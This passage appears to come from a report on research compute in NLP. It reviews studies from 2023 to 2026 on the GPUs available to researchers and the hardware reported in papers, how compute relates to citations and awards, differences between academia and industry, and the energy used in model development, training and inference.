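Schwartz has continued to work on reviewing, though compute is no longer the main subject. He and Rogers co-chaired the committee that wrote *ACL Standing Committee on Peer Review (COPR) Report 1* (Schwartz, Rogers and colleagues, 2025). Its members also included Yuki Arase and Noah Smith from the 2021 working group. After another survey of the community, the committee recommended cutting ARR's reviewing rounds from six a year to five, and the executive agreed in February 2025. By 2026 the most pressing shortage in ACL reviewing was of reviewers. Since October, ARR has accepted only as many submissions as its reviewers can handle, and authors who do not provide a qualified reviewer or chair have to enter a lottery.

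## How later studies measured the same things, 2023 to 2026

### Other surveys of researchers

The 2021 survey may have attracted mainly people with complaints about compute. In *Resource Democratization*, four researchers at Georgetown University asked whether such complaints came from a "vocal minority" in AI as a whole. In mid-2022 they surveyed US researchers, using a list of about 31,000 email addresses, most of them for people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses.

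Most respondents thought skilled people mattered more than compute. For their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge or talent as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would spend first on hiring people and about a fifth on compute. The Georgetown team concluded that compute shortages affect "a small minority of AI researchers".

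In the 2022 survey, 76% of respondents had revised a project at least sometimes over two years because they lacked compute, and 57% had rejected at least one for that reason. The second figure is very close to the 57.4% of respondents in 2021 who had been unable to run an important experiment, although the questions and periods differ. Compute shortages were common in both surveys, but the 2022 survey also asked about shortages of data and staff, which were worse for most respondents.

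The 2021 answers did not show whether blocked experiments mainly affected people with the least hardware. In the 2022 survey, people who used more compute changed their plans for lack of it more often than people who used little, and worried more about future access. Perhaps they had chosen projects that need a lot of compute.

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Most (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower. The sample was small, and the team recruited it through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, still relied on the survey's figures in November 2026.

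Khandelwal's team also estimated how long academics would need to train existing models on four GPUs, by timing a few training steps and extrapolating to a full run. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. On four A100s, a common data-centre GPU, it would take 41 days with standard settings and 18 days with the best combination of known techniques. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would still take 170 days. Academics can therefore train small models from scratch if they can wait several weeks, but they depend on others for anything much larger.

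In 2019, Strubell and colleagues proposed a shared, publicly funded computing centre. The US has since run a pilot for a national AI resource, and Allen and Taufer say the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators. But sharing does not guarantee equal use. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities were about 71% of the users of the existing national systems and used roughly three quarters of the computing time.

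### What authors report in their papers

Surveys depend on who answers them. Two later teams instead collected the hardware details that authors state in their papers.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 papers accepted at eight AI conferences between 2022 and 2024. All were about foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The median was four GPUs and the average was 46. As in the 2021 survey, a few very large values account for the gap.

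The language model that extracted the details found the number of GPUs in only 16.5% of the papers. The true share is probably higher, because in a check on 312 papers, two researchers found the number in 172 and the model found it in 116.

The 312 papers came from a survey of 229 first authors, who told the team what they had actually used. (The 2021 survey also happened to have 312 respondents, 229 of whom gave a number of GPUs.) The team could compare the author's answer with the published number for 140 papers. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 65 cases (46.4%), fewer in 21, and the same number in 54. Some authors had left experiments out of the paper. Others had used several sets of GPUs and reported only the one they used for most of their experiments.

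Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 NLP papers from the main programmes of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2020 and 2025. For each paper with enough detail, they took the largest set of GPUs and multiplied the number of GPUs by the peak speed of that GPU model in TFLOP/s (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The result is the paper's reported GPU capability. It doesn't account for how long the GPUs ran, so using eight GPUs for an afternoon counts the same as using eight for three months.

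The share of papers that state both the model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Among papers with usable details, median capability rose almost fourteenfold, from about 91 to 1,248 TFLOP/s, which is the peak speed of four A100s. Most of the increase came from faster chips and from authors moving from one or two GPUs to between three and eight. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. Part of the increase may come from a change in which authors report their hardware.

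Chen's team found that compute was distributed very unequally across more than two thousand papers. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing capability had between 83.9% and 89.9% of the total. The 2021 survey found a similar pattern across people, with about an eighth of them having 90% of the GPUs, but that figure depends heavily on five respondents.

They could also compare countries, which Lee and colleagues could not. Of papers with at least one institution in China, 30.4% were in the top fifth for capability in their year, the highest share of any country. Papers from Israel, Spain and Switzerland were in the top fifth less often than average. Only about 14% of the 2021 respondents worked in Asia or Australia, so the survey may have missed many well-equipped researchers.

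### Whether more compute makes work more valued

In the 2021 survey, about two thirds of respondents felt at least sometimes that the community would have valued their work more with more compute. Chen's team had no data on how researchers felt, but they could check whether papers with more capability received more citations and awards.

The top fifth of papers by hardware capability received 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards. Both shares would be about 20% if hardware made no difference, so these papers did somewhat better than others, but by far less than one might expect from their share of the hardware.

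Chen and colleagues then ranked papers by citations within the same topic and year. They adjusted for the conference and the number of authors and institutions. Papers with ten times the capability ranked 3.52 percentage points higher on average. If the hardware caused the whole difference, using 40 GPUs instead of four would have moved a paper from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd or 54th. In a second ranking, from the citation database OpenAlex, the difference was only 1.26 points and could have been due to chance.

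Rankings understate rare, very large successes, because a paper with 2,000 citations may rank only slightly above one with 200. When the team modelled the number of citations instead, ten times the capability was associated with a 61% higher expected count. The chance of being among the most-cited tenth of papers rose by 3.84 percentage points, an increase of more than a third from a base of about 10%. The team's conclusion that GPUs explain little of a paper's influence is true of most papers, but a researcher hoping for a very widely cited one may have more reason to want extra GPUs.

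It is unclear how much of this the hardware causes. Groups with many GPUs often also have well-known members, whose papers attract citations anyway. When the team also accounted for the authors' earlier citations, experience and institutions, the average gain in rank fell from 3.13 to 2.74 points among the 2,077 papers with enough data.

The 2021 question gave "accepted instead of rejected" as its example of work being valued more, but all of these papers had passed peer review. Hao and colleagues came closer to testing this with 613 rejected or withdrawn papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes rejected papers public. The rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average than the accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar, so lack of compute is unlikely to be the usual reason for rejection, at least at ICLR. The respondents who answered "sometimes" in 2021 were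 probably closest to the truth.

### Why the studies disagree about academia and industry

The later studies give different answers on whether researchers in industry have more compute than academics:

| Study | Measure of compute | Industry compared with academia |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPUs available to each person | Sectors differed overall, but no pair differed significantly |
| *Resource Democratization* | GPU-hours for each person's most compute-intensive project | No meaningful difference |
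| Hao and colleagues | Number of GPUs and total speed | No significant difference per paper, but companies dominated the highest speeds |
| Chen and colleagues | Number of GPUs multiplied by peak speed | 84.8% higher for papers with industry participation |

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies measure compute. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that training Pythia-1B would take eight days on four H100s (the newest GPUs in their test), 18 days on four A100s and 77 days on four RTX 3090s, which are gaming cards. Counting GPUs would make the three setups look equal. Counting GPU-hours is even more misleading here, because training the same model would seem to take almost ten times as much compute on the gaming cards as on the H100s.

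In the 2022 survey, academics spent significantly less than industry researchers for about the same number of GPU-hours. They may have used slower, cheaper chips or received university discounts. Some may also have answered "zero" because their institution had already paid for the hardware.

The teams also assigned papers to sectors differently. Hao and colleagues used the senior author's institution, so a paper by three Google engineers and a senior professor would count as academic. Chen's team checked whether any company took part. The first method can attribute a company's hardware to a university, and the second can do the reverse.

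Researchers in industry probably have considerably more computing power than academics, but much of the advantage comes from faster chips and a minority of very large projects. The 2021 survey could not detect the difference in chip speed because it only counted GPUs. None of the later comparisons separates small companies from large ones, so it remains unexplained why researchers at small companies had so few GPUs and so little trouble running experiments.

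### Work that researchers never did

Published papers cannot show how much research a lack of compute prevented. If researchers with four GPUs only attempt projects that can run on four, their papers will report four GPUs, even if the researchers wanted 40.

Khandelwal and colleagues write that academic groups often decide against controlled experiments that involve training models from scratch. Even with models below a billion parameters, only 17% of their respondents did such experiments. They give an example from computer vision of how this can harm a field. Researchers at first credited the success of CLIP, a 2021 model that links images with text, to its training objective. About three years later, more careful experiments showed that the objective deserved less of the credit.

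Papers can also omit compute that researchers used. Researchers seldom describe failed experiments, and those who use a commercial model over the internet may report no GPUs, although the model runs on the provider's GPUs. These researchers are limited by their budget for using the model, which a survey that repeated the 2021 question about GPUs would not measure.

Surveys are still the best evidence about research that never happened, despite their bias. The 2021 answers about blocked experiments may overstate the problem, but the hardware listed in published papers cannot refute them, because those papers describe only research that was done.

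### Energy used for training, development and inference

In 2021, most respondents chose training and model selection as pressing environmental factors, and only a fifth chose inference. At the time, developers who published energy figures usually covered only the final training run. Two members of the working group, Emma Strubell and Jesse Dodge, later helped measure energy use beyond that run.

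Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, recorded how much power GPUs drew while the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built its OLMo models. They started from the "Green AI" formula and noted that developers usually leave out H, the number of training runs. The 813 development runs, in which the developers tried different settings, data and designs, emitted 159 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The final runs emitted 312 tonnes, so development caused about a third of the emissions from computing.

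Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that development took 82.2% of GPU-hours for Olmo 3, the institute's next generation of models. Development emitted 2,757 tonnes, compared with 647 tonnes for the final runs. They give the earlier share as about 50% of all compute, but in the 2025 paper development was half as large as final training, or about a third of the total, so the increase was larger than they state. They attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

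Companies show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final training runs took up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) computing budget, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest paid for experiments and other work, such as generating training data.

The respondents who worried about model selection in 2021 were therefore right, and perhaps more respondents should have chosen it. Some who chose "training" may also have been thinking of trial runs, since the questionnaire did not clearly separate the two.

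Inference is harder to judge because it depends on how many people use a model. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues simulated it by sending 2,400 chat requests to models on a single GPU. At one request per second, OLMo 2 7B caused 119 grams of emissions, or about 0.05 grams per request. Its final training run had emitted 52 tonnes, so inference would overtake training after about 1.05 billion requests. When all the requests arrived at once, the GPU could process many of them together, and that number rose to 20.9 billion. Counting emissions from development would raise it further.

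A research group that tests this model on a million questions would therefore cause about a thousandth of the emissions from the model's final training run. A popular chatbot could pass a billion requests within weeks or months, so putting inference last made sense for research, but less so for widely used products.

Company spending gives a rough idea of how computing was divided between R&D and inference in 2025. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for R&D and $2.7 billion on inference. Two smaller companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D computing and $38 million on inference in nine months, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in six months. All three spent more on R&D than on inference, as most respondents in 2021 might have guessed. But inference made up 40% of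 the total at Anthropic, which had by far the most revenue, compared with 21% at MiniMax and 5% at Z.ai. Inference spending could overtake R&D spending as companies gain customers.

These figures measure dollars, not energy, and they do not cover all of AI. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Inference may account for a different share of the remaining compute.

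The survey's categories of training and inference have also begun to overlap. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many trial answers and the training rewards the good ones. Generating these answers is the same computation as inference. It used 87% of the energy in the last training stages of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before it answers. A respondent today could reasonably count that energy as training or as inference.

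The footprint of developing large models is hard to call negligible, which is how some respondents in 2021 saw the footprint of NLP research. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) estimated that the energy used to train AI models had grown exponentially over a decade, and that more efficient hardware and cleaner electricity had not stopped the growth in environmental impact. Olmo 3 caused about 4,251 tonnes of emissions, including those from data generation and hardware manufacture. By the conversion factors that Strubell and colleagues used in 2019, about 570 researchers would each have to run five GPUs nonstop for a year to cause as much.
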